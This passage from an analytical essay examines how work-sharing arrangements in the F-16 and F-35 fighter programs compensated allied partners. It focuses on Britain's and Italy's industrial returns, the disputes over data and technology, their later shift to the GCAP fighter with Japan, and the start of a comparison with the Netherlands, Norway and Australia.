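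The arrangement cost the United States much less. According to Staats, the Air Force projected a net cost increase of $70 million to $241 million for its own 650 aircraft. The RAND study later estimated the increase at 4 to 5 percent. The extra business from European participation covered most of the cost of buying parts in Europe.

Co-production also made the F-16 harder for Congress to cut. Staats warned that the four governments and their contractors had reached a "point of no return" before the United States had approved full-scale production. They were already paying for factories and tooling, so a change to the program could have caused a political crisis in four allied countries.

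### From advice against partners to eight of them

By 1994 the United States could no longer afford a separate new fighter for each service within its defense budget, and the Pentagon began to study a single aircraft for several of them. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wanted a design suitable for export. But Kapstein recounts that it warned that "co-development should be minimized", because foreign partners would add requirements, complicate management and raise difficult questions about sharing secret technology. The program's managers initially agreed and did not look for foreign partners.

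Late that year Congress ordered them to include a version that could take off from a short deck and land vertically. The US Marine Corps and the Royal Navy both needed a replacement for their Harriers. The British government had already committed to the Eurofighter and was unlikely to pay for developing a replacement alone. On December 20, 1995, Britain joined the program. It agreed to contribute $200 million, about 10 percent of the cost of the concept phase, and received a say in the aircraft's requirements and design. Other countries followed at lower levels.

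Lockheed Martin won the main F-35 contract over Boeing in October 2001. For the development phase, the United States offered three levels of partnership, depending on how much a country paid. The figures below are from GAO's 2003 report and exclude contributions in kind, such as Denmark's offer of an F-16 for flight tests.

| Partner | Level | Payment ($ million) | Share of development cost (%) | Planned purchase (aircraft) | Staff in program office |
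|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | I | 2,056 | 6.2 | 150 | 10 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 3.1 | 131 | 5 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 2.4 | 85 | 3 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.4 | 100 | 1 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 0.4 | 48 | 1 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3 | 48 | 1 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.3 | 60 | 1 |
| All partners | | 4,535 | 13.7 | 722 | 23 |

The Pentagon originally wanted about $2.5 billion from Britain, which did not have the money. It then reduced its targets for the other partners in proportion, and no partner met its original target.

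Besides a chance at contracts, the payments entitled partners to receive their aircraft before later foreign buyers and to collect levies on sales to those buyers. The United States also excused Britain, Italy and the Netherlands from the research and development charges it normally adds to the price, and the Level III partners could ask for the same treatment. In the compensation test, these benefits count mostly toward S, the cost saved, because they make the foreign aircraft cheaper.

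Influence and access to technology depended on a partner's level. British officers helped set requirements and choose the winning design, while Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. Britain could use the program's data to design, build or support any version of the F-35. Italy's rights covered the conventional and vertical-landing versions, and Dutch rights covered the conventional version and the F-16. Level III partners could use the data only for the joint project. As GAO describes them, none of these rights extended to designing a new national fighter, though a partner's engineers would gain experience they could use elsewhere.

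### The contracting rules

The development agreement contained the best-value rule but required competition for subcontracts only as far as practical. The US law on cooperative arms programs bars any requirement for industrial or commercial compensation not specified in the agreement, so a partner could not demand an offset as an ordinary buyer might.

Governments signed a further agreement in 2006 for production, support and later upgrades. The Netherlands signed in November, and Canada, Australia and Britain in December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Denmark, Italy, Norway and Turkey also joined. Under the agreement's contracting clauses, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts*, each country submits its national requirements to the program. The contracting officer is the "exclusive source for providing contractual direction and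 instructions to Contractors", so a partner that wants a change to its aircraft cannot instruct Lockheed Martin directly.

The program was still awarding work by best value in 2015, according to *International Acquisition Programs*, a paper by a US Air Force officer (Chace 2015). Under the Pentagon's explanation of the rule, which Chace quotes, once Lockheed Martin or one of its main suppliers had chosen a firm, it would give that firm further contracts without competition as long as the firm met its targets for price, schedule and performance. A firm that won a small development contract could therefore expect years of production work, and its rivals might not get another chance to compete for it.

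### How promises softened the rule

Lockheed Martin needed partner governments to join and later to buy aircraft, so it had good reason to promise them more than a fair competition. It sent engineers and sales staff to assess local firms, and in some countries it signed agreements listing the contracts those firms could bid for and the contracts' potential value. Pentagon officials told GAO that these agreements were necessary to secure political support in those countries.

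In at least one case the company promised a foreign contractor a set amount of work, enough to provide much of the return its country expected. Pentagon officials said they did not know exactly what the agreements contained. They supported using them in the negotiations, but conceded that such promises departed from competition and hoped they would not become widespread. Chace reports that the program justified at least one exception to competition as "strategic sourcing", meaning that it awarded a contract to keep a partner's support, and other partners objected.

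Lockheed Martin also said it might skip competitions for longtime suppliers, and it expected that production might require traditional work-sharing in countries with little aerospace industry. The Pentagon could influence the company through award fees, because the development contract had no fixed profit. Lockheed Martin could earn up to about $2.5 billion in these fees, and for one six-month period the program office judged it partly on whether it gave partner firms opportunities to compete.

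The contest between Lockheed Martin and Boeing also encouraged generous offers. According to Kapstein, each company had at least seven British subcontractors besides BAE Systems, Britain's largest defense firm, and many of these subcontractors worked for both sides. Those that did would receive contracts whichever company won.

The F-35 program therefore did apply its best-value rule, but it made political exceptions. These exceptions raised p, the chance that promised work would arrive, more for a country whose support program officials feared losing than for a partner that trusted the rule and did not complain.

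### What the partners expected and what they had won

The Pentagon studied the likely industrial returns in 2003. Chace gives estimates, made at the start of the development phase, that partners would receive roughly $5 to $40 in revenue for every dollar they invested, not counting work on aircraft sold to other countries.

These figures are revenue, not net gain. At $5 of revenue per dollar paid, a country recovers its payment through work alone if at least 20 cents of each dollar of revenue is net gain. At $40, it needs only 2.5 cents. If the contracts arrived, the payment was a doubtful bargain at the low estimate and almost certainly a good one at the high estimate. Both estimates also depended on aircraft sales over several decades.

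In May 2004 GAO reported that F-35 subcontracts worth about $14 billion had been awarded by the end of 2003, a little over two years into development. American firms had won 73.9 percent of the value and British firms 24.2 percent. Firms from the other seven partner countries had won about 1.6 percent, or roughly $225 million, although those countries had pledged almost $2.5 billion. British firms had won about $1.65 for each dollar Britain had pledged, compared with 9 cents for the other seven as a group. Under guaranteed return, British firms would have received about 5 percent of the work and firms from the other seven about 6 percent.

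The comparison somewhat understates the smaller partners' prospects. GAO counted only the main subcontracts and some of those one level below, and Lockheed Martin expected countries with less developed industries to win most of their work in production, when they could make parts to an existing design. But the early figures still show how unevenly competition divides work when partners' industries differ so much. BAE Systems had a place on the main design team and Rolls-Royce had a large share of the engine work, while most other foreign firms were bidding for much smaller pieces.

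Several governments were already unhappy, and some told GAO that political support at home depended on winning contracts worth about as much as their payments, or more. One partner said American companies were reluctant to go through the export licensing needed to work with its firms, and that some of those firms could not get a license in time to bid. The program had needed more than 400 export authorizations in the concept phase and expected to need over 1,000 in development. In October 2002 the State Department approved a single authorization that let American suppliers share certain unclassified data with more than 200 partner firms, but it excluded sensitive areas such as stealth, radar and propulsion.

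FlightGlobal's *Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin and USA face disclosure issue* reported that Italy was in "tough negotiations" over its work, Norway was rethinking its participation, and even Britain had concerns. But some members of Congress thought too much work was going abroad. A senior US defense official told FlightGlobal that proposed "buy American" legislation would end the international program. Existing law was less of a threat because all eight partners had trade agreements with the Pentagon that exempted them from the law's domestic preference, much as the Air Force had exempted Canada in 1950.

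### Why the United States wanted partners

Kapstein argues that the Pentagon shared the work on the F-35 mainly to win European markets. It could have developed the aircraft alone and sold it abroad afterward, as the Defense Science Board had recommended. But American arms purchases fell by about 37 percent between 1994 and 2000, while exports rose from 22 to 37 percent of defense aerospace sales. European governments were paying for the Eurofighter, the French Rafale and the Swedish Gripen. Their defense firms were merging into companies almost as large as the American ones, and officials in Washington feared a "Fortress Europe" that would stop buying American weapons.

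Kapstein compares the F-35 to a Trojan Horse, since shared work helped get it into other countries. When a government joins the program, its firms receive contracts or hope to. The firms and their workers then have a reason to lobby for the aircraft, and politicians who care about jobs vote for the money to buy it. Once the country has the F-35, it depends on American parts and upgrades for decades. Sharing the work pays for itself if it brings in enough orders, even when foreign suppliers add cost and complexity.

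The other common explanations are that the United States wanted money, compatible equipment or foreign technology. Each has to account for why the Pentagon chose a partnership over a simple export sale.

Cost sharing explains part of the decision. The partners' $4.5 billion was useful, but they did not have to pay for overruns. Between GAO's 2003 and 2004 reports, the estimated development cost rose from $33.1 billion to $40.5 billion, and the United States covered the entire increase. Partners may also add cost by bringing more requirements. RAND's *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* found that the F-35 would probably cost more over its life than three separate aircraft for the American services, largely because the services' needs were so different.

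The partners' orders were probably worth more to the United States than their payments toward development. By Moravcsik's rule of thumb for output and price, adding 722 partner aircraft to 2,443 American ones would reduce the unit price by about 6 to 8 percent. The United States then expected to spend about $167 billion on its own aircraft, so it would save at least $10 billion, more than twice what the partners paid. This supports Kapstein's emphasis on sales, provided the partners would not have bought the aircraft anyway.

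A common aircraft makes it easier for allies to fight together and share spare parts, which is a good reason to sell them the F-35. But interoperability is a weak reason to develop the aircraft with them, because an ordinary export sale would have the same effect. Allies can also make different aircraft communicate with one another. And the partners' F-35s were not going to be identical to the American ones, because US disclosure policy limited the technology the partners could receive.

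The case for foreign technology is also limited. Foreign contractors had less than 1 percent of the subcontract value of the F/A-18E/F, an American naval fighter of the same period. The United States could have licensed any foreign technology it wanted, as it had with the Harrier. GAO found that the F-35 program office knew of only two cases of a foreign company developing or supplying an unclassified critical technology, and an American firm was a co-developer in both. A reviewer of Kapstein's paper objected that European partners were contributing significant technology. Britain's share of the early contracts suggests that its firms, at least, had much to offer.

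Kapstein's explanation is the strongest of the four for most of the partners, but it fits Britain less well. The 1995 agreement came from a shared need to replace the Harrier, and Britain had no other supplier for a replacement, so the United States did not need to create a lobby there to interest the government. Later partners could have bought European fighters, and Chace notes that some of them gave industrial participation a higher priority than the aircraft's requirements.

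Foreign partners also gave the F-35 political protection in Congress, because cancelling an international program would damage relations with allies. The same was true of the F-16. Kapstein weighed this benefit against the risk of hold-up by the same partners.

Kapstein's explanation of why the United States made the offer does not establish whether the resulting lobbies changed what any government bought, or how they affected the next generation of fighters. Kapstein also warned that an American-led group with exclusive technology could provoke outside countries, including France, to invest more in their own weapons. Work shares may therefore encourage rival programs elsewhere, even if they restrain the countries that receive them.

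### Who controls the data, software and upgrades

Making part of an aircraft gives a country some bargaining power but little control over how the whole aircraft works. The United States decides which technology to release. Early in the F-35 program, several partners complained in formal letters to Washington that without more technical data they could not plan for "sovereign support", meaning the ability to maintain the aircraft independently. A partner that wants to add its own missile must normally pay to integrate it, unless the other countries agree to make it part of the standard aircraft.

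The most serious known dispute over data concerned ALIS, a Lockheed Martin logistics system that air forces used to plan missions, order spare parts and guide repairs. Some partners feared that the data it sent to the United States would let the American military and Lockheed Martin see when and where their aircraft were flying. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, cites internal Pentagon documents according to which at least two countries threatened to leave the program or stop sending data. The documents do not name them. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who led the program, said that no partner had ever made such a threat to him.

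In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract to develop a system that would let foreign users control what they sent. Some partners were using it by the middle of 2019. Partners have this kind of leverage because costs often rise for the others when one country leaves a joint program (Hunter, Sanders and Cohen 2016, *Designing and Managing Successful International Joint Development Programs*). The system also cost far less than losing a customer for dozens of aircraft would have.

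The concession let a country restrict the information leaving its own air force. But the country still relied on an American company's software to keep its aircraft flying, and that loss of autonomy belongs in V.

### The program's present size and readiness

The F-35 now dominates Western fighter production. *US DoD, Lockheed Martin finalise contract for nearly 300 F-35s* (Jennings) reported an agreement for 296 aircraft for American and foreign customers, with deliveries from 2026. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 more aircraft for the United States, according to *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026). The framework also covers foreign orders, spare parts and support, but Congress must still approve and fund the American purchases. The United States already operates more than 800 F-35s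 and plans to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s, which would bring its total close to the number it planned in 2003.

Partner firms therefore have a long production run to supply. Keeping the aircraft ready to fly has been much harder. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which aircraft could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, and the share in which they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. A shortage of spare parts was one of the main causes. The program office's new support plan needs $13.7 billion more than the office had expected to spend through 2031, including over $7 billion for additional parts and other material, but suppliers of some key parts lack the capacity to make enough of them.

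The readiness problem affects both sides of the compensation test. It could raise G by bringing more orders to partner firms that make or repair the scarce parts. It also makes the F-35 a poorer substitute for a national fighter, since an aircraft that is often unavailable provides less defense for its price. The same American-led office manages support for the partners' aircraft, so a country that makes F-35 parts may still have to wait for the ones its own air force needs.

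## Britain and Italy: large work shares and a return to their own fighter

Britain and Italy were the two largest foreign contributors to the F-35's development, and their firms have won billions of dollars of work on it. Both are now developing another fighter with Japan, and Italy expects its part of that development to cost more than 90 F-35s. But the two countries gave up much less than fighter programs of their own to join the F-35, so their new project is not strong evidence against the idea that work shares can secure lasting restraint.

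### What each country gave up

Britain and Italy were already developing the Eurofighter with Germany and Spain when they joined the F-35, and they continued, so their firms had work on both aircraft. The four governments divided Eurofighter production in proportion to their orders. Of the 620 aircraft they planned, Britain wanted 232 and Italy 121, so British firms expected about 37 percent of the work and Italian firms about 20 percent. Engineers in both countries also designed important parts of the aircraft and of its radar and engine.

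Britain wanted the F-35 mainly to replace the Harrier, the jump jet that flew from its small aircraft carriers. Italy wanted to retire several older types of aircraft at once. SLDinfo's *F-35 Italy FACO* (2015) lists 90 F-35s as the replacement for 253 Tornados, AMXs and Harriers.

Britain came closer to having a national program to give up. In the early 1980s British Aerospace, which made the Harrier, designed a supersonic jump jet, the P.1216, and built a full-size mock-up, but the government never ordered a prototype. In the 1990s the company built Replica, a full-size model of a stealth aircraft, to measure how easily radar could detect it. Britain therefore had much of the technology, although nobody had yet combined stealth, supersonic speed and vertical landing in a working fighter.

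Money was the greater obstacle. A British jump jet had few certain buyers apart from Britain, which in 2003 planned to buy 150 F-35s. If Britain could have developed its own aircraft for $11 billion, a third of what the Pentagon then expected to spend developing all three versions of the F-35, development would have cost $73 million for each of 150 aircraft, before any production costs. Britain paid about $14 million per aircraft toward developing the F-35. On these assumptions, joining saved it about $9 billion in development costs at a time when it was also paying for the Eurofighter. A national successor to the Harrier was technically plausible, but even if British firms had won no F-35 contracts, it would have been worth choosing only if the government valued it at about $9 billion more than the F-35.

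Britain could also have done without a jump jet by buying the French Rafale or the American F/A-18 for its carriers, or by adapting the Eurofighter to fly from them. Of the three, only the Eurofighter was partly a British design.

Italy had less to give up, because it was choosing among joint and foreign aircraft. The F-35 work therefore could not have compensated it for abandoning a national program. Italy had never put a supersonic fighter entirely of its own design into service, and had developed the Tornado with Britain and Germany and the AMX with Brazil. More Eurofighters could have taken over some of the Tornado's missions, and Italian firms would have had about a fifth of the production and a say in the design. The vertical-landing F-35 was the only modern replacement for the navy's Harriers.

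### Britain's work and what it cost

Britain committed $2 billion, or £1.7 billion, to F-35 development in 2001. By 2025 its firms had won about £22 billion of contracts, according to *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. That is about £13 of revenue for each pound originally committed, within the range of 5 to 40 in the program's early estimates for partners. The contracts repaid the £1.7 billion if at least 8 percent of their value was net gain to the British economy, which seems likely.

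British companies make at least 15 percent of each F-35 by value, while Britain is buying less than 5 percent of the aircraft. If the program builds 3,100 aircraft, a 15 percent share equals the work in 465 of them. Britain plans to buy 138, so its firms would do more than three times as much work as they would if they were guaranteed a share in proportion to Britain's purchases.

The expected number of F-35s has changed since the early 2000s because Turkey's order is gone, some partners have changed their plans, and countries outside the partnership have placed orders. The United States alone now expects to buy about 2,500 aircraft, and Britain's 15 percent share of that work is equivalent to building 375 of them. Every 100 aircraft for other customers add work equivalent to 15 more. Britain had ordered only 48 by mid-2025 and had announced plans for another 27.

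Published work shares can differ because the engine has its own contract. The Pentagon buys the aircraft from Lockheed Martin and the engine from Pratt & Whitney, so a share of Lockheed Martin's contract excludes the engine. Suppose, for illustration, that the engine is a fifth of the total price and British firms make 15 percent of everything else. If they make no part of the engine, their share of the complete aircraft is 12 percent. But Rolls-Royce supplies the lift system that allows the F-35B to land vertically. If British firms had a quarter of that version's propulsion work, their share of it would be 17 percent. Even a 12 percent share of 3,100 aircraft would equal the work on 372 complete aircraft.

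The National Audit Office also estimates that Britain had spent at least £11 billion on the F-35 by 2025, and concludes that industrial benefits had outweighed government investment by two to one. But the £22 billion counted as industrial benefits is turnover. If a fifth of it was net gain, the benefit was £4.4 billion. The ratio also depends on the date, because by then Britain had paid for only about a third of the aircraft it plans to buy and a few years of flying. The auditors estimate that all 138 aircraft will cost £71 billion through 2069. The defense ministry's published figure of £18.76 billion covered only 48 aircraft until 2048.

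When the audit appeared, a ministry spokesman cited the £22 billion in contracts as evidence of the program's "significant economic benefits", according to the BBC's *Delays and shortages in UK's F-35 jet fleet, watchdog says*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, has advertised more than 20,000 British jobs from the F-35. Spread over the 24 years from 2001, the £22 billion comes to about £46,000 a year for each of 20,000 jobs, which would barely cover a skilled engineer's pay. The jobs figure must therefore describe only the busier years of production, or include jobs well beyond the firms that hold contracts.

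Still, few governments have gained more than Britain from a joint weapons program. Britain paid early, and its large aerospace firms could win work by competing for it. But it has ordered a smaller share of its planned fleet than most other partners, and it added no aircraft to its contracts between 2016 and mid-2025. The auditors warned that this slow progress could undermine Britain's standing in the program.

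### The dispute over technology

Britain's payment also bought it 25 percent of the votes on design and development decisions. In 2001 the United States agreed that Britain would be free to decide where and how to operate its aircraft. But five years later British ministers were still unsure whether they would receive enough technical information to do so.

Britain wanted to maintain and upgrade the F-35 without asking Washington each time, which required access to sensitive designs and software. American export law restricted that access. The Bush administration had favored exempting Britain from many arms export licenses, but senior members of Congress feared that secrets would leak to other countries and blocked the exemption.

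In March 2006 the British procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the F-35 without the technology it needed to operate the aircraft independently. In May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the F-35 with "operational sovereignty". The House of Commons Defence Committee considered this promise too general and advised the government to prepare a "Plan B" and turn to it if firm assurances did not arrive by the end of the year. Drayson signed the production agreement in December, and the two countries set out Britain's requirements in a separate annex.

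Britain bargained at a good time, when it was the largest foreign customer and had not yet signed for production. A threat to leave would have been much less believable after it had built carriers around the F-35B.

The agreement protected Britain's freedom to use the aircraft better than its freedom to change them. In 2009 an American program official said that no partner would receive the F-35's source code, which programmers need to alter its software. Britain, Australia and Canada instead prepare their own mission data, which the aircraft use to recognize threats, at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida. The British defense ministry defines "freedom of action" as being able to use the F-35 at a time and place of its choosing, and it has built four of the five facilities it considers necessary for this. It delayed the fifth, which would check that the aircraft remain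 stealthy, into the 2030s to save money.

British missiles show the limits of this arrangement. The Ministry of Defence wanted Spear 3 and Meteor in service on the F-35 by December 2024 and now expects both in the early 2030s. A British supplier caused part of the delay to Spear 3. But Meteor was already in service on other aircraft, and the American-led program office gave too few opportunities to integrate it with the F-35. The US government also owns the shared spare parts until a partner fits them to its aircraft. Britain can send its F-35s on a mission that Washington dislikes, but it needs American cooperation to arm them with a new missile and to keep them flying for long.

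### The second engine

Rolls-Royce expected much more engine work than it received. In the 1990s Congress told the Pentagon to develop a second engine for the F-35, so that two manufacturers would compete on price and a fault in one engine would not ground every aircraft. General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed this engine, the F136, and Rolls-Royce was responsible for 40 percent of the work.

In early 2006, during the dispute over technology, the Pentagon proposed ending the F136 to save money. The Senate hearing at which Drayson spoke was about this engine. Congress rejected the proposal and funded the engine for another five years. In February 2011 the House of Representatives voted to cut the funding, and in April the Pentagon terminated the contract after spending about $3 billion. The two companies funded the work themselves for a few months, then gave up in December.

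If the F136 had powered half of 3,100 aircraft, Rolls-Royce's share would have equaled the work in 620 engines, though competition between the two manufacturers might have raised or lowered that figure. British firms had won this work on merit, but it also depended on each year's American budget, and Britain, which had votes on the F-35's design, had none in Congress. The early contracts had therefore overstated p, the chance that promised work would arrive.

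Britain stayed in the F-35 program after losing the engine, and it had good reasons to accept the loss. Rolls-Royce still had its work on the lift system, other British firms had years of production work ahead, and the government was already building the carriers.

### Italy's bargain at Cameri

Italy centered much of its F-35 participation on a plant at Cameri air base in Piedmont, the only one in Europe that assembles the aircraft. The state owns the plant, and Leonardo, Italy's largest defense company, runs it. Workers there assemble F-35s for Italy and the Netherlands, make wings for the wider program, and maintain and upgrade aircraft.

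*What the F-35 Program Really Costs Italy*, in Start Magazine, gives detailed figures from the Italian Court of Auditors' 2026 review of the program. Italy had spent €11.84 billion by June 2025, about three times the original estimate. The table compares what Italy expected with what it got.

| | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End of development testing | 2012 | 2023 |
| Full-rate production | 2015 | 2024 |
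| Italy's part of shared production-phase costs | $903 million | $2.8 billion, possibly rising to $3.3 billion |
| Contracts for Italian firms by mid-2025 | $9.62 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Jobs | 3,500 to 6,400 | 3,861 at the end of 2024 |

The contracts came to about $7 for each dollar of Italy's $1,028 million development payment, near the bottom of the range that partners had expected. They look worse against Italy's total spending of €11.84 billion, which was worth at least $13 billion at 2025 exchange rates. Italian firms had won less than 60 cents of work for each dollar of public spending, while British firms had won about two pounds for each pound. However, Italy's total includes its investment in Cameri, which should bring work for decades, and the auditors counted only contracts held directly by Italian suppliers, not by their subcontractors. Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney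 also see up to $20.1 billion of opportunities for Italian firms by 2046, though these may not become orders.

Whether the jobs promise failed depends on which promise is used. L'Indipendente's *L’Italia ha speso 11,8 miliardi (il triplo del previsto) per comprare gli* (2026) compares the outcome only with the top of the range, 6,400, and reports a large shortfall. The 3,861 jobs are within the range, though close to the bottom. But 557 of them involve preparing Italian bases for the aircraft, which the Italian state pays for itself, and without them the total falls below 3,500. Before 2012 the defense ministry had spoken of 10,000 jobs, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Ci sono problemi per l’F35*, a critical account. The ministry later lowered the figure to about 6,000.

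Cameri was expensive. Its cost had passed €800 million when Daily Compass' *Il finto dibattito parlamentare sui caccia F-35* criticized the project. By mid-2025 it had reached €1.31 billion, or about €340,000 per Italian job in the program, partly because Italy was expanding the maintenance center to serve the region. Final assembly has also been slow. The first aircraft left the line in March 2015, and Italy had received 40 by January 2026, fewer than four a year. The line's total output is higher because it also assembles Dutch aircraft.

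The Cameri plant tied Italy more closely to the F-35, because keeping it busy requires continued orders from Italy or other countries. In 2012 the government cut its planned purchase from 131 aircraft to 90. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Italy Trims F-35 Buy* put the saving at $6.6 billion out of $19.8 billion. The auditors blame the smaller fleet for much of the later shortfall in contracts, even though the program is supposed to award work on best value. Their earlier review found that slower ordering would save €1.2 billion over five years but could weaken Cameri against rival maintenance centers, including the British base at Marham, according to Defense News' *Italy’s audit court gives F-35 cautious approval* (2017). They also concluded that leaving the program would bring heavy losses, as Blitz Quotidiano's *F-35, Corte dei Conti* reported. Italy has since raised its planned purchase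 to 115.

Italian officials have defended the program as more than a purchase. At a December 2012 hearing in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, a senior procurement official said the ministry wanted every major arms purchase to bring operational, technological, employment and growth returns. Of these, the technological return has been the weakest. The auditors found that making wings, assembling aircraft and maintaining them depend mostly on mechanical skills, whereas the most advanced technology is in the radar and other sensors. Italy was also a partner without the power to shape decisions, so it had little influence over costs or which technologies the Americans shared.

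### Why both joined Japan

In July 2018 Britain announced plans for a new fighter called Tempest, and Italy joined the following year. Japan was then planning a replacement for its F-2 fighter. In December 2022 the three countries merged their plans into the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which aims to have an aircraft in service by 2035. Britain and Italy intend it to replace their Eurofighters but will keep their F-35s. Italy's defense ministry describes the F-35 and the new fighter as complementary.

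Japan also wanted control, partly because of its experience with the F-2. In the 1980s it had planned to design that fighter at home, but under American pressure it agreed to base the aircraft on the F-16 and gave American firms about 40 percent of the work. The United States then withheld some of the F-16's flight-control software, so Japanese engineers had to write their own. Having accepted joint work in place of a national fighter once, Japan chose partners for its next one that would let it modify the aircraft more freely.

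Italian Defense Minister Guido Crosetto said that in GCAP "each nation must have industrial return, technological return" and that no one nation would be in charge, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Italy's Court of Auditors describes GCAP as an attempt to overcome the country's weak position in the F-35, but adds that the equal partnership is so far only planned.

Britain, Italy and Japan, the three founders, each have a one-third share (楊, 2026, *日英義次世代戰機開發聯盟擴大 加拿大正式加入*). BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company whose industrial partners include Mitsubishi Heavy Industries own Edgewing, which designs the aircraft. Rolls-Royce, Italy's Avio Aero and Japan's IHI are developing the engine, and another group with members from all three countries handles the electronics. A joint agency awards the main contracts for the three governments. In the F-35 program, by contrast, Italy had a minor share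 and could not instruct the contractors.

Equal control of GCAP is expensive for Italy, whose estimated development cost rose from €6 billion in 2021 to €18.6 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *18 billion bill for sixth-generation fighter, no M5s and Avs*. Italy's parliament authorized €8.8 billion of this in February 2026. Army Recognition's *Italy’s GCAP fighter program investment now costs more than its F-35 fleet* compared the new total with about €18 billion for 90 F-35s. At that average price, Italy could buy 93 more F-35s for what it expects to spend before GCAP produces an operational aircraft. Some of the €18.6 billion pays for Italian engineers and will return as skills and exports, so not all of it is the price of autonomy. Still, Italy is accepting a much higher cost for a one-third say in GCAP's decisions than it paid for a small part in the F-35.

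### GCAP in late 2026

GCAP nearly ran out of money in 2026 because Britain was months late with its defense investment plan. During the delay, Japan's prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain. The partners kept their companies working under a £686 million contract that expired on June 30. Britain published the plan that day, committing £8.6 billion over four years (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Three days later the governments gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion.

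Britain delayed because it was short of money, not to extract better terms from its partners, so this was not hold-up in the strict sense. But the delay showed that, with equal shares, any of the three GCAP governments can stop the work by failing to fund its third. When the United States faced higher costs on the F-35, it could pay them and continue.

Edgewing opened its first GCAP engineering site, in Turin, in October (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*). British and Japanese sites should follow within months. Canada became GCAP's first observer in July, with no financial commitment (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026, *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet*).

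Germany is a more important candidate. Its plan to develop a fighter with France collapsed in June after their companies failed to agree. On November 2 the German and British defense ministers discussed whether Germany could join GCAP, and the German minister, Boris Pistorius, said the schedule and division of roles would have to be settled. *U.K., German Defense Chiefs Discuss Japan-Linked Fighter Project* (2026) also quotes the British minister saying that Britain favors German participation but will decide with Japan and Italy. Two weeks later Italy offered Germany observer status as a first step, according to *Italien unterstützt Deutschlands Einstieg in das gemeinsame Kampfjetprojekt mit Japan* (Ziegler, 2026). Germany wants a decision in the first quarter of 2027, the German news agency dpa reported in *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation*.

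As a fourth equal partner, Germany would share the development costs but take a quarter of the work that the founders have already divided among themselves. If development costs €60 billion, as 楊 suggests it might, each founder would pay €15 billion instead of €20 billion, and its firms would lose a quarter of their work. Renegotiating roles could also delay an aircraft that Japan needs by 2035. Germany's order would lower the unit price for everyone, so the founders have an incentive to sell Germany the aircraft while keeping most of the design work.

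### Skills or control

One explanation for the return to an independent fighter is that F-35 work preserved the necessary skills. British engineers worked on the main F-35 design team, Rolls-Royce developed the lift system, and a British branch of Leonardo developed an advanced radar decoy that several NATO countries now use. Experience with stealth must have been useful too. But the National Audit Office reports that the defense ministry does not measure how much British industry learned from the program, so the size of this benefit is unknown. In Italy, auditors found that most of the work at Cameri involved less advanced skills.

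The Eurofighter probably did more than F-35 work to preserve the ability to design a fighter, since British and Italian firms shared responsibility for the whole aircraft and continued to develop its sensors and weapons. Other countries' choices support this, as France and Germany planned a new fighter without having been F-35 development partners, and Japan already had experience from developing the F-2. F-35 production does not seem to create design ability in a country that lacks it. The Netherlands, Norway and Denmark all won F-35 work, but none had a fighter design industry comparable to Britain's and none has started a fighter program.

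Dissatisfaction with American control explains more of the motive. The Italian auditors made the connection directly, and Britain had fought for operational sovereignty a decade before it announced Tempest. But both countries wanted control before they became dissatisfied with the F-35. They had shared control of the Eurofighter throughout, and GCAP lets them keep that position when the Eurofighter retires. The United States also had not offered them a partnership in its next fighter, the F-47, which it is developing alone. If they wanted their engineers to help design a new fighter, they had to start one or find partners outside the United States.

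The F-35 may have delayed that decision. In 2005 Britain ended its Future Offensive Air System, a study of what should replace the Tornado bomber, and it did not announce another crewed combat aircraft until Tempest 13 years later. F-35s and Eurofighters took over much of the Tornado's role. Britain was also short of money and fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so it might have waited as long without F-35 contracts. At most, the F-35 met British and Italian needs for one generation of fighters, and the work that came with it did not persuade either country to rely on another country's fighter for the next.

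## The Netherlands, Norway and Australia: partners with no national fighter to give up

The Netherlands, Norway and Australia also joined the F-35's development and won work on the aircraft, but none of them had a fighter program to cancel or a realistic plan to start one. They serve as a comparison group because their work shares could not have induced them to give one up. With V removed, the compensation test reduces to whether paying to join early was a better way to get a foreign fighter than waiting and buying one.

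The Netherlands had come closest to a complete aircraft industry. Fokker, founded in 1912, designed passenger aircraft and assembled F-16s for several European air forces. After it went bankrupt in 1996, the government backed firms that made components instead of whole aircraft, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Dutch Government to Industry*. Norwegian firms had made parts for the F-16, and Kongsberg, which is majority-owned by the state, designed missiles. Australia had assembled American and French fighters under license, but the only fighter of its own design to enter service was the Boomerang of the Second World War.

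### The Dutch choice

In 2002 the Dutch air force expected to start replacing its F-16s in about ten years. The cabinet explained its plans in a February letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16*, 2002). The air force had compared six aircraft and found the F-35 the most effective and the cheapest, at €41.4 million each, against €51.6 million for the Eurofighter and €59.4 million for the Rafale. These were the suppliers' indicative prices, and nobody had yet built a production F-35.

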